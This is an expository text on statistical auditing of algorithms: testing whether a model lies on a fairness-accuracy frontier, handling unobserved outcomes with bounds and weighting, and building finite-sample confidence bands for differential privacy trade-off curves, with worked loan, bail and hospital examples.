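A court might also hesitate to call a model an improvement if it makes more mistakes about one of the groups, which may not show up in overall accuracy. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, define a frontier that uses each group's error rate separately. If e₁ and e₀ are a model's error rates in groups 1 and 0, its disparity is the gap between them, |e₁ − e₀|. One model improves on another if neither error rate is higher and the gap is no larger, with at least one of the three strictly lower. The frontier consists of the pairs of error rates that no available model improves on.

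Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three kinds of file and may not use group membership. Each group has 100 applicants.

| File | Group 1: applicants | Would repay | Group 0: applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Weak | 30 | 5 | 30 | 13 |

The lender makes an error when it approves someone who would default or refuses someone who would repay. If it approves only strong applicants, it makes 30 errors in group 1. It approves 5 strong applicants who default, and refuses 20 middle and 5 weak applicants who would have repaid. The next table gives the error rates for this rule and three others.

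| Files approved | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and middle | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Strong only | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Strong, and a random half of weak | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Approving everyone is not on the frontier, because approving only strong files is better on all three criteria. The other three rules are on the frontier.

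The first two rules have the same overall accuracy, 0.66. On the trade-off curve from earlier sections, with the error gap as the disparity, the first rule would be well above the curve, so an auditor with enough data would flag it. The same rule passes on the frontier of Liang and colleagues, because switching to the second rule would raise group 1's error rate from 0.20 to 0.30. A test against their frontier is therefore less likely to flag a model that favours one group, but a flag is harder to dispute, because the model could be improved without raising any group's error rate.

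The third rule is odd because it makes the error rates equal but leaves both higher than if the lender approved only strong files. Liang and colleagues prove that lowering both groups' accuracy for fairness can be justified only if the inputs are group-skewed, meaning that the same group has the lower error rate under the rule that is best for group 1 and under the rule that is best for group 0. The example meets this condition, because approving only strong files is the best rule for group 0, yet group 0 still has the higher error rate. "Justified" means only that a designer who cares enough about the gap would choose such a rule. A rule's being on the frontier is not a reason for a lender to adopt it, and a lender could reasonably refuse to approve weak files at random.

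If the two best rules instead give different groups the lower error rate, the inputs are group-balanced. The frontier then has no such section and runs only from the best rule for one group to the best rule for the other. According to Liu and Molinari's *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liang and colleagues also prove that banning the use of group membership is strictly harmful exactly when the other inputs are strictly group-balanced. In the skewed example, a lender free to use group membership could approve middle files from group 1 only, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.38. That improves on the first rule in the table but not on the second, because the gap would grow from 0.08 to 0.18. A designer who cares mainly about the gap might therefore prefer the second rule even without the ban.

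### Describing the feasible set

The feasible set contains every pair of error rates that some model can achieve. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because a lender can toss a coin for each applicant to choose between two models. Each group's error rate is then the average of its rates under the two models, so the new pair of error rates is the midpoint of the line between the two models' points. Varying the coin's bias gives the other points on the line. In the example, the lender can approve or refuse each of the three kinds of file, which makes eight rules. On a plot of the two error rates, these rules and their mixtures fill a six-sided shape.

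This argument requires the class to include the mixtures. Without coin tosses, the error rates of logistic regressions could form a shape with dents. Liu and Molinari avoid this problem by allowing every rule that turns the recorded facts into a probability of approval. Their frontier is therefore unrestricted in the sense used for the Adult data, although the rules can use only the inputs the lender is allowed to use.

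A convex shape is completely described by the straight lines that touch it. Imagine holding a ruler at a fixed angle and sliding it toward the shape until they meet. The support function records where the ruler stops at each angle:

h(q) = maximum of q₁e₁ + q₀e₀ over all feasible pairs (e₁, e₀)

where the two numbers in q set the angle. Negative values of q turn the maximum into a minimum, which is what an auditor needs in order to find the lowest achievable errors.

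With equal weights on the two groups, the ruler gives the lowest possible average error. The auditor can calculate this one kind of file at a time. Approving strong files causes 5 errors in group 1 and 15 in group 0, an average of 10, while refusing them causes an average of 30, so the best rule approves them. Approving weak files causes an average of 21 errors and refusing them causes 9, so the best rule refuses them. For middle files, both decisions cause an average of 15, so either is equally good. The total is 10 + 15 + 9 = 34, so no rule based on these files can have an average error rate below 0.34. Because of the tie over middle files, the ruler rests against the whole side of the shape that joins the first two rules in the table.

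The side of the frontier that leads to equal error rates needs a different angle, because 5e₀ − e₁ is at its minimum of 1.60 there. Approving only strong files gives 5 × 0.38 − 0.30 = 1.60, and adding half of the weak files gives 5 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 1.60. The negative weight on e₁ means that closing the gap along this side involves more errors in group 1.

The method is practical because the auditor doesn't have to search through models. Real applications have thousands of combinations of facts, so the auditor trains a model to predict, for each combination, the errors that approval and refusal would cause in each group. For any choice of weights, the best rule picks the decision with the lower weighted error, and averaging that error over all applicants gives the support function. In the 2025 version of their paper, Liu and Molinari do this with debiased machine learning. It predicts the errors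 in each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts, and calculates the average so that small prediction errors have little effect on it.

### Testing whether a model is on the frontier

To test a model, Liu and Molinari consider all the pairs of error rates that would improve on it, achievable or not. The model is on the frontier if this set meets the set of achievable pairs only at the model's own pair. Since both sets are convex, that happens exactly when a straight line can separate them.

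For the rule that approves strong and middle files, the line e₁ + e₀ = 0.68 separates the feasible pairs from the improvements. Every feasible pair is on or above it, and every improvement is on or below it. No line separates them for the rule that approves everyone, because approving only strong files is both feasible and an improvement.

With real data, the auditor has to estimate the model's position and the feasible set. The null hypothesis is that the model is on the frontier, so rejecting it supports the challenger. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the test statistic is

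√n × ( distance of the model outside the feasible set + overlap between improvements and the feasible set )

In the population the first term is always zero, because the model's error rates are feasible by definition, but in a sample it may not be. If the auditor's predictions are poor, the estimated feasible set will tend to be too small, and a good model can lie outside it on the better side. This makes the statistic large, and the test may reject the model for being better than anything the auditor found. An auditor should therefore check that the overlap is responsible for a rejection. A confidence region doesn't have this problem, since a poor reference model only raises the upper edge.

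Another difficulty arises when the model is on the frontier. It then makes the same decisions as the best rule for some choice of weights, so its measured error and the estimated frontier rise and fall together from sample to sample. Their difference almost disappears, and the usual comparison with a sampling distribution fails. Liu and Molinari solve this by tossing a coin for every person in the data. Depending on the result, the person counts one and a half times in the estimate of the model's position and half in the estimate of the feasible set, or the other way round. This restores enough variation to calculate a critical value. But two auditors with the same data can then reach different verdicts, so the auditor should fix the random seed in advance.

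Another version of the test uses no coin tosses and is meant for auditors who care only about shortfalls large enough to matter in practice. As the sample grows, the test's chance of wrongly rejecting a model on the frontier approaches 0, and its chance of detecting such a shortfall approaches 1. It gives up some power to detect smaller shortfalls.

### Distance from the fairest point

Liu and Molinari also estimate how far a model is from the fairest point on the frontier, the feasible point with the smallest gap in error rates, and derive the estimate's distribution in large samples. They suggest the estimate can help a decision-maker weigh equity against business efficiency.

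In the loan example, the fairest point is (0.40, 0.40). On a plot, the rule that approves only strong files is about 0.10 away from it, and the rule that approves strong and middle files is about 0.22 away. Both rules are on the frontier, so neither distance is a shortfall. Moving from the strong-only rule to the fairest point would increase errors in both groups. The distance therefore reflects how much weight a lender gives to equal error rates, not whether the lender could have done better without a trade-off.

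The 2025 version of the paper applies the framework to algorithms used in hospital care management. Liu and Molinari found alternatives on the frontier that improve both accuracy and fairness. This agrees with the earlier sample-splitting test of the hospital algorithm. Unlike that test, their method constructs the better algorithms as well as showing that they exist.

### Guarantees for large samples only

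All of these guarantees are asymptotic. As the sample grows, the chance of wrongly rejecting a model on the frontier approaches the intended 5%, but no formula bounds how far it may be from 5% with 2,000 or 20,000 cases. Hoeffding's bounds hold at any sample size. Fallah and colleagues analyse finite samples, but for linear regression with squared error.

The guarantees depend on how well the auditor can predict errors from the facts of a case. Whether or not outcomes are missing, Liu and colleagues require the typical prediction error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. At a rate of exactly n^(−1/4), going from 10,000 cases to 160,000 would halve the error. Common machine-learning methods can reduce the error fast enough under suitable conditions, but an auditor with one dataset can't verify that those conditions hold.

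The theory also assumes that few people are close to a tie between the two decisions. The loan example breaks this assumption, because all 60 middle files are tied when the groups have equal weight. If the facts vary smoothly, ties are rare and the feasible set has a rounded edge. Deciding some applications at random is then never optimal, because a lender could do better by using the details in those applicants' files. For facts that take only a few values, the 2024 version of Liu and Molinari's paper suggests adding a little random noise, which changes the feasible set only slightly.

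Liu and Molinari ran simulations to see how the tests perform in finite samples. Simulations are the main way to check an asymptotic method, but they cover only the populations that researchers choose to simulate. An auditor could run similar simulations with data that resemble the audited case, including its sample size and the size of its smaller group.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Every calculation so far, including those in the section on missing group labels, has assumed that the auditor knows each person's true outcome. But a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants would commit misconduct before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

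Suppose the lender in the example used to rely on loan officers, who interviewed applicants and were good at picking those who would repay. The auditor's held-out data contain repayment records only for the applicants the officers approved.

| File | Group 1: approved | Repaid | Group 0: approved | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 of 40 | 28 | 25 of 40 | 20 |
| Middle | 15 of 30 | 12 | 10 of 30 | 8 |
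| Weak | 5 of 30 | 3 | 5 of 30 | 4 |

An auditor who measures models on these 90 people gets very misleading results. Each cell gives the error rates in group 1 and group 0, and the gap between them.

| Files approved | All applicants | Approved applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 0.30, 0.38, 0.08 | 0.34, 0.425, 0.085 |
| All | 0.40, 0.52, 0.12 | 0.14, 0.20, 0.06 |

On the held-out data, approving everyone looks better than the strong-only rule on all three counts, although it is actually worse on each. The auditor would therefore flag the strong-only rule, which is on the true frontier, and recommend approving everyone, which is off it.

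The model's measured position is off by about 0.04 in each group, but the frontier is off by much more. Most approved applicants repaid, whatever their group and kind of file, so approving everyone appears to be the best possible rule. That rule's error rates of 0.14 and 0.20 are far below anything the lender could achieve among all applicants.

A larger sample wouldn't help, because the officers would select applicants in the same way. Keeping the calibration set separate from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because the officers' choices affect both.

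### Bounds for any pattern of missing outcomes

The most cautious approach makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. In group 1, the strong-only rule is wrong about 17 of the 50 approved applicants and could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of the other 50, so its true error rate is between 0.17 and 0.67. In group 0, the range is 0.17 to 0.77. These ranges don't account for sampling error, which would widen them.

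We can't learn much about one model from ranges that wide, but comparing two models is easier. As with the direct test in the previous section, the comparison depends only on people for whom the models disagree, so missing outcomes for everyone else have no effect. Liu and colleagues require the same pattern of missing outcomes for the audited model and every alternative, because combining the best case for one model with the worst case for another may describe a situation that can't occur.

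An auditor can flag a model even when outcomes are missing. In one bail example, a court's model predicts misconduct for every defendant with a certain kind of record. The table gives the number of these defendants per 100 people in each group.

| Defendants with this kind of record | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 25 | 13 |
| Released, misconduct | 5 | 3 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 10 | 4 |

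An alternative model predicts no misconduct for these defendants and agrees with the court's model about everyone else. The comparison favours the court's model most if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct. Even then, the court's model makes 25 errors in group 1 and 13 in group 0, compared with 15 and 7 for the alternative. The alternative's error rate is therefore lower by at least 0.10 in group 1 and 0.06 in group 0, whatever the detained defendants would have done.

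Liu and colleagues measure disparity by demographic parity, which depends only on a model's predictions, so missing outcomes don't affect it. If the court's model predicts misconduct for 60% of group 1 and 35% of group 0, the disparity is 0.25. If the alternative predicts it for 20% and 15%, the disparity is 0.05. The alternative is better for both groups and fairer, so the court's model is not on the frontier.

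The general method follows the same logic. The auditor fills in every missing outcome with the audited model's prediction, which makes the model right about all those people. Any alternative is then wrong wherever it disagrees with the model about them, so this choice of outcomes makes the model hardest to beat. If some alternative still beats it, the model is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are. If none does, at least one set of possible outcomes puts the model on the frontier, and the auditor can't rule that set out without further assumptions.

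The method also finds a single alternative that works under every pattern. Liu and colleagues prove that its disparity is no larger than the audited model's and that it reduces each group's error rate by at least J∗. No other model with an equally small disparity can guarantee a larger reduction for both groups. In the bail example, J∗ is at least 0.06 because one alternative guarantees that much. The alternative uses the recorded facts but not group membership, so a ban on using group membership doesn't rule it out.

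In the loan example, the method can't show that approving everyone is a bad rule. Filling in the missing outcomes with that rule's predictions means assuming that everyone the officers refused would have repaid. Under that assumption, refusing weak files would turn away 28 people in group 1 who repay and avoid only 2 who default. The data can't rule out the assumption, although the officers would consider it absurd. More bad models will pass as the number of missing outcomes grows.

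The theorem also requires that, for every combination of recorded facts, the lender has seen some people with those facts repay and others default. A lender that always refuses weak applications doesn't meet this requirement.

The results concern the population distribution and don't allow for sampling error. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues were still developing a test for samples. But an auditor can already use the direct test for one alternative chosen on separate data, with the missing outcomes filled in as before. The measured difference in accuracy then estimates the smallest possible reduction in the error rate. With 1,000 people per group and the proportions in the table, the one-sided 95% normal lower bounds on the reduction are 0.067 in group 1 and 0.036 in group 0. With the margin of 0.077 from Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor can confirm a reduction in group 1 but not in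 group 0.

Liu and colleagues also describe the set of all positions that are on the frontier under at least one pattern of missing outcomes. On a plot, this set could resemble a confidence region, but its width comes from the missing outcomes, so more data of the same kind won't eliminate it. Different points in the set may require different patterns, so a plausible-looking curve drawn through it may not be the frontier under any pattern.

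### Selection on recorded features

The other approach assumes that selection depends only on recorded facts. Under this assumption, among people with the same recorded facts, those whose outcomes the lender saw are as likely to repay as the others. If officers had chosen half of the middle files in group 1 at random, about 10 of those 15 people would have repaid. Counting each person who repaid twice would give about 20, which is the correct total.

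Liu and colleagues generalise this by giving each observed person a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that a lender or court would observe the outcome of someone with the same facts. They combine the weights with predictions, so that each person contributes

predicted error + (Z / π) × (observed error − predicted error)

where Z is 1 if the auditor knows the outcome and 0 otherwise. People with missing outcomes contribute only the prediction, and the others correct its average error. This gives one estimate of the frontier instead of a range of possible ones. It also works for other measures of accuracy and disparity, including those that depend on the true outcome, and the auditor can run Liu and Molinari's test on the results.

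If the assumption fails, weighting can make the estimates worse. In the loan example, the officers also used what they learned in interviews, so the approved applicants in each row were better than the rest. The weights treat these few well-chosen applicants as typical. For the strong-only rule, the weighted error rates are 0.45 and 0.56. The true rates are 0.30 and 0.38, so the uncorrected estimates of 0.34 and 0.425 are closer. An auditor can't detect this problem from the held-out data, because doing so would require the missing outcomes.

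The weights also require π to be above zero for every combination of facts. If a lender approves only 2% of applicants with weak files, each one approved stands in for 50, and a few unusual repayments can move the whole frontier. If it approves none, the auditor has no evidence about that group.

In a dispute, a flag based on bounds is stronger than one based on weighting, because the organisation can't answer it by speculating about people whose outcomes nobody saw. Passing the bounds test does little to help the organisation, since a model can pass merely because too many outcomes are missing. If the flag is based on weighting, the organisation can object that loan officers or judges knew things that aren't in the file. The challenger would then have to show how the decisions were made, for example by applying a formula to the recorded facts, with some random variation.

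A lender can create such evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording each person's chance of approval. The assumption then holds by design, though some of the loans will go bad. A court has much less freedom to experiment, so an auditor of a bail model will more often have to rely on the bounds.

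## Privacy audits: a band that covers the whole curve

Missing outcomes are less of a problem when auditors can generate their own data. In a privacy audit, the auditor runs a system many times, sometimes with one person's record in the data and sometimes without, and checks how well the outputs reveal whether the record was included. The results form another trade-off curve, between two kinds of error. In *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, Shi, Wang and Ma (2026) construct a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once and is valid at any sample size. They also prove which parts of such a band need assumptions.

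### Guessing whether a record is in the data

Differential privacy is a guarantee about systems that publish results from personal data, such as statistics or trained models. The system adds random noise so that including or leaving out one person's record has little effect on the probability of any output. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits that effect. At ε = 1, one record can change the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72.

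Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. One record changes the count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution needs a scale of at least 1 to guarantee ε = 1. If a programmer halves the scale by mistake, the system guarantees only ε = 2, which is weaker privacy, and nobody can detect the error from a single published number.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) warns that subtle flaws in the code can invalidate the promised protection. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) reports an audit of an open-source method for training neural networks that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. The audit found, with 99.9999999% confidence, that the code did not provide the promised privacy.

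An attacker who sees the output and knows all the other records tries to guess whether the last one is there. A false alarm is a guess that the record is present when it isn't, and a miss is the opposite mistake. Write a for the false-alarm rate. The trade-off curve is

T(a) = lowest miss rate of any rule with a false-alarm rate of at most a

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes this curve as the boundary between achievable and unachievable pairs of error rates. If the record has no effect on the output, the attacker can only guess at random, and T(a) = 1 − a. If the output always reveals whether the record was included, T(a) = 0. The curve never rises, because raising the permitted false-alarm rate only adds to the rules the attacker can use. It is convex because the attacker can choose randomly between two rules.

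The privacy promise is a benchmark curve:

f(a) = max( 1 − e^ε × a, e^(−ε) × (1 − a) )

The first part follows from the definition of ε. If a rule raises a false alarm with probability a, it can detect a record that is present with probability at most e^ε × a, so it misses the rest. The second part applies the same limit to the outputs for which the attacker guesses "absent". (Many real systems make a slightly weaker promise, with a second parameter that permits a small extra probability of a leak.)

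At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an attacker's miss rate must be at least 86.4%. With the correct noise, the lowest miss rate for the hospital's count is exactly this limit. With half the noise, it falls to 63.1%, which violates the limit.

In a privacy audit, the auditor tests the curve itself and flags the system for a violation if the true curve falls below the benchmark. This is the opposite direction from a fairness audit, in which the auditor flags a model for being too far above the curve.

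A differential privacy guarantee applies to every possible dataset and every record in it, but each audit tests one pair of datasets that differ in a single record. A violation for that pair refutes the guarantee, while a pass is weak evidence about other pairs, so auditors try to pick a record that is likely to stand out.

### One correction for every cut-off

The auditor runs the system n times without the record and n times with it. If the output is complicated, such as a trained network, the auditor first reduces it to a single score, such as how well the network predicts the record. This reduction can hide a leak but can't create one. The auditor then applies a threshold rule, guessing "present" when the score is on one side of a cut-off.

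Each cut-off has a measured false-alarm rate and a measured miss rate, and the auditor wants to use whichever cut-off gives the strongest evidence. Choosing it after seeing the results would normally invalidate the bounds. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW for short, solves this. It limits the largest error across all cut-offs:

P( largest error in the measured share of scores below any cut-off > η ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nη² )

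The auditor applies it once to the runs without the record and once to the runs with it, allowing each half of the tolerated failure rate α. (Shi and colleagues write δ for this rate.) The correction is then

η = √( ln(4/α) / (2n) )

DKW covers every cut-off with the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality, allowing for errors in both directions, gives for a single cut-off fixed in advance. It can do this because nearby cut-offs classify almost all scores the same way, so their errors are almost the same. With 2,000 runs of each kind and α = 0.05, the margin is about 0.033. A union bound over a grid of just 40 cut-offs would require 0.045.

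The test adds the correction to both error rates and flags the system if, for any cut-off,

measured miss rate + η < f( measured false-alarm rate + η )

The table applies this to two attacks, each on a different system that promises ε = 1.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Measured false-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Lowest miss rate allowed at 0.05 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
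| Corrected false-alarm rate | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Corrected miss rate | 0.733 | 0.783 |
| Lowest miss rate allowed at 0.083 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Flag | Yes | No |

Without the correction, both attacks look like clear violations, since 0.70 and 0.75 are far below 0.864. With the correction, only the first attack is flagged, though the second system could still be flagged because of another cut-off.

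The auditor can also turn these measurements into a lower bound on ε by finding the strongest violation they support. The first attack shows that the true ε is at least 1.17, while the second shows only that it is at least 0.96, which is compatible with the promise.

The proof that false flags are rare is short. Suppose the system keeps its promise and no measured rate is off by more than η. For every cut-off,

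measured miss rate + η ≥ true miss rate ≥ f( true false-alarm rate ) ≥ f( measured false-alarm rate + η )

The first inequality holds because the error is at most η. The second holds because the promise limits every rule an attacker could use, including every threshold rule. The third holds because f never increases. The test therefore can't flag the system unless the DKW bound fails, which happens with probability at most α. The argument works for any output distributions, as long as the runs are independent.

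### Audits that skipped the correction

In many published audits, researchers tried a range of cut-offs and reported the best result as if they had chosen that cut-off in advance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect of this by simulating systems with known privacy levels. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting, aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. In one setting, uncorrected audits overstated the leak more often as the data grew, from 1.8% of the time with 100 runs of each kind to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. The DKW method's error rate never exceeded 0.07%, so it was valid but much more cautious than necessary.

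Dorseuil and colleagues then reran earlier audits with valid methods, and the lower bounds on ε fell by 5% to 93%. The largest drop was in a 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues of an image classifier with a privacy guarantee of ε = 1, where the average bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Some of this reduction comes from the valid methods being conservative, not from correcting the earlier mistake.

One of DKW's two weaknesses is that its correction is the same size at every cut-off, so it overwhelms small error rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01, a guarantee of ε = 1 lets an attacker detect the record at most 2.7% of the time. But with 2,000 runs of each kind, the audit would flag a violation only if the measured detection rate were above 15%. This is a serious limitation because the strongest evidence against a training method often comes from very low false-alarm rates.

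DKW also requires independent runs, which are expensive if each run trains a network. Some auditors save money by inserting many test records into a single training run, but the scores then all depend on the same network, so DKW doesn't apply. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off on one part of the data and calculating the bound from the rest.

### Detecting real violations

A test that never flags anything would also meet the guarantee against false flags. To guarantee that the test catches violations, Shi and colleagues have to assume something about which rules are best for the attacker.

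By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rules guess "present" when the ratio of the output's likelihood with the record to its likelihood without it is high enough. If this ratio only rises, or only falls, as the score increases (a monotone likelihood ratio), the best rules are threshold rules. This holds for Laplace noise, and for normal noise if the record shifts the average without changing the spread.

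Under this assumption, the test flags a system with probability at least 1 − α if some threshold rule has

true miss rate < f( true false-alarm rate + 2η ) − 2η

The correction counts twice because the measured rates can be off by η, and the test then adds another η. The hospital's halved noise is a large enough violation for the test's guarantee to apply. At a false-alarm rate of 0.06, the true miss rate is 0.557, and with 2,000 runs of each kind the guarantee covers any miss rate below 0.591. If the noise were only 20% too weak, ε would be 1.25, and the guarantee would not apply at this sample size.

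A test cannot avoid a gap of this kind between the promise and the violations it can reliably catch. Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, point out that a system can exceed its promise by so little that no sample of a given size could reveal it. They therefore use two benchmarks, the promise and a weaker curve, and require the test to catch only systems that violate the weaker one. For threshold rules, they prove that no test could shrink the gap by more than logarithmic factors.

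### Violations that no test can find

Without an assumption about the attacker's best rules, an auditor can miss a leak even when the gap is very large. Shi and Ma prove this by constructing such a case.

Suppose that without the record, the system's output is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With the record, the output always falls in one of a billion tiny intervals, chosen at random in advance from the billion times a billion equal intervals that make up this range. An attacker who has the list of chosen intervals can check whether the output falls in one of them. This attacker always detects the record when it is present and raises a false alarm only once in a billion times when it is absent, so the system has almost no privacy.

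An auditor without the list sees 2,000 numbers that look random. The only clue that the intervals exist would be two outputs in the same tiny interval, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. A test that flagged this system would also have to flag perfectly private systems.

Shi and colleagues state the result in terms of two worst-case probabilities. For any sample size and any test,

P( flagging a system that keeps its promise ) + P( missing a real violation ) ≥ 1

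This holds however far apart the two benchmarks are, provided the weaker one is above zero at a false-alarm rate of zero. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and flagging 5% of systems at random, which would falsely flag 5% of compliant systems and miss 95% of violations. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) had already found a related limit. If an auditor can efficiently verify a privacy guarantee from a system's outputs, someone can also efficiently break it by telling two databases apart.

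### The dividing line

An auditor can take a middle course between assuming threshold rules and assuming nothing, by assuming that the attacker's best rules belong to some larger family. For example, a rule might guess "present" when the score falls in any of three intervals. Shi and colleagues prove that the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the property that matters. This is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset.

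Given two points on a line, an interval can contain both, either one, or neither. With three points, it can't contain the outer two without the middle one, so the family of single intervals has VC dimension 2. Threshold rules that can point in either direction also have dimension 2, and rules made of up to K intervals have dimension 2K. A family that allows any number of intervals has infinite dimension.

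A test with guarantees exists if the dimension is finite. If it is infinite, the impossibility result applies, even when the auditor knows that the best rules belong to the family. A family of infinite dimension can pick out any subset of an arbitrarily large set of points, so, as in the hidden-interval example, the leak can be in a subset that the auditor has no realistic chance of finding.

The general test works like the one for threshold rules, but its correction depends on the dimension and on the measured error rate t:

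correction = √( c × min(t, 1 − t) ) + c

c = 4 × ( VC dimension × ln(2n) + ln(32/α) ) / n

The square root makes the correction smaller when t is close to 0 or 1, which addresses DKW's weakness at low false-alarm rates. But the constants are large. In the example with 2,000 runs of each kind, the correction for threshold rules at a false-alarm rate of 0.05 is 0.094, nearly three times DKW's 0.033, and the first attack no longer triggers a flag. The correction is smaller than DKW's only with more data and lower false-alarm rates. With 100,000 runs and a rate of 0.001, the general correction is 0.0023 and DKW's is 0.0047.

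The test still works when the best rules fall outside the family, as long as the output distributions are close to a pair whose best rules belong to it, but a violation must then be larger for the test to detect it. Shi and colleagues apply this to log-concave distributions, a broad class of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal and Laplace. The best rules for two such distributions can involve any number of intervals, so the family containing all of them has infinite dimension. Rules with a limited number of intervals come close enough, and the auditor can allow more intervals as the sample grows.

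### From the test to the band

An auditor who has no particular privacy guarantee to check can still test every possible benchmark curve and keep those that the data don't rule out. The remaining curves give a confidence band.

To find the upper edge, the auditor adds the corrections to each rule's measured error rates. At a false-alarm rate of a, the edge is the lowest corrected miss rate among rules whose corrected false-alarm rate is at most a. In the earlier example, because of the first attack, the edge is at most 0.733 at a false-alarm rate of 0.083. Since the corrections hold for all rules at once, the edge is valid along the whole curve with probability at least 1 − α, and the auditor can examine any part of it without a further correction.

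For the lower edge, the auditor subtracts the corrections instead. With DKW's correction, the first attack's true false-alarm rate is at least 0.017 and its true miss rate is at least 0.667. If the best rules are threshold rules, the true curve at 0.017 is no lower than 0.667. The auditor repeats this for every rule. Because the true curve is convex, the auditor then replaces the resulting edge with the highest convex curve that lies on or below it.

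The upper edge needs no assumption about the system, because an attacker could use any rule the auditor measured. The lower edge is valid only if the best rules belong to the family. In the hidden-interval example, threshold rules do no better than random guessing, so the lower edge would be close to 1 − a, while the true curve is almost zero. Shi and Ma prove that no other method can avoid this problem, because a lower edge that is valid for every possible system has to be close to zero even for a system with perfect privacy, which makes it useless.

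Fairness audits have the same asymmetry. An attack or a reference model proves that its own results are achievable, but no number of attacks or models can prove that nothing better exists. The lower edge therefore always depends on an assumption, about the training gap in a fairness audit and about the attacker's best rules in a privacy audit. Fairness auditors could also use the DKW correction to cover each group's rate at every setting at once, when the settings of a reference model differ only in the cut-off they apply to one score.

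### Simulations with a known curve

Shi and colleagues tested their methods on simulated outputs. In the first experiment, the record shifted the average of a normal or Laplace distribution, and the promise allowed a shift of up to 1. They tested four shifts within that limit and three above it (1.2, 1.5 and 2), using between 100 and 5,000 samples from each distribution, and repeated each combination 100 times.

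The test never flagged a system that kept its promise, even when the shift was exactly 1. It caught violations more often as the shift or the sample grew. The test did almost as well as a hypothetical one set in advance to the cut-off that reveals the largest violation, an idealised version of a method that Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025) proposed in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*. It sometimes did slightly better, because it can use any cut-off that happens to give strong evidence in the sample. Searching through all the cut-offs therefore barely reduced its ability to detect violations.

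The second experiment measured the band's coverage with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 samples from each distribution. The band contained the entire true curve in all 1,200 repetitions, although the target was 95%. This is much stronger evidence than a single successful calibration set, but it also suggests that the band is wider than necessary. Shi and colleagues used the general correction, which is 0.046 with 20,000 samples and an error rate of 0.3. The DKW correction is also valid for these threshold rules and would be 0.010. Both distributions satisfy the assumption behind the lower edge, so the experiment doesn't show how badly that edge can fail when the assumption doesn't hold.

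In the third experiment, outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 without the record and concentrated in two separate intervals with it, so threshold rules were not the best. Tests that searched over rules with up to two intervals needed the least data to detect the violation. Tests limited to one interval needed more data because a single interval can capture only half of the difference between the two distributions. Tests that allowed three or four intervals also needed more, because the larger families have larger corrections and offered no better rule.

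An auditor rarely knows the right number of intervals, so Shi and colleagues also ran the tests for one, two, three and four intervals together. They divided the tolerated failure rate among the tests and flagged the system if any test did. This combined test performed almost as well as the one with the right number.
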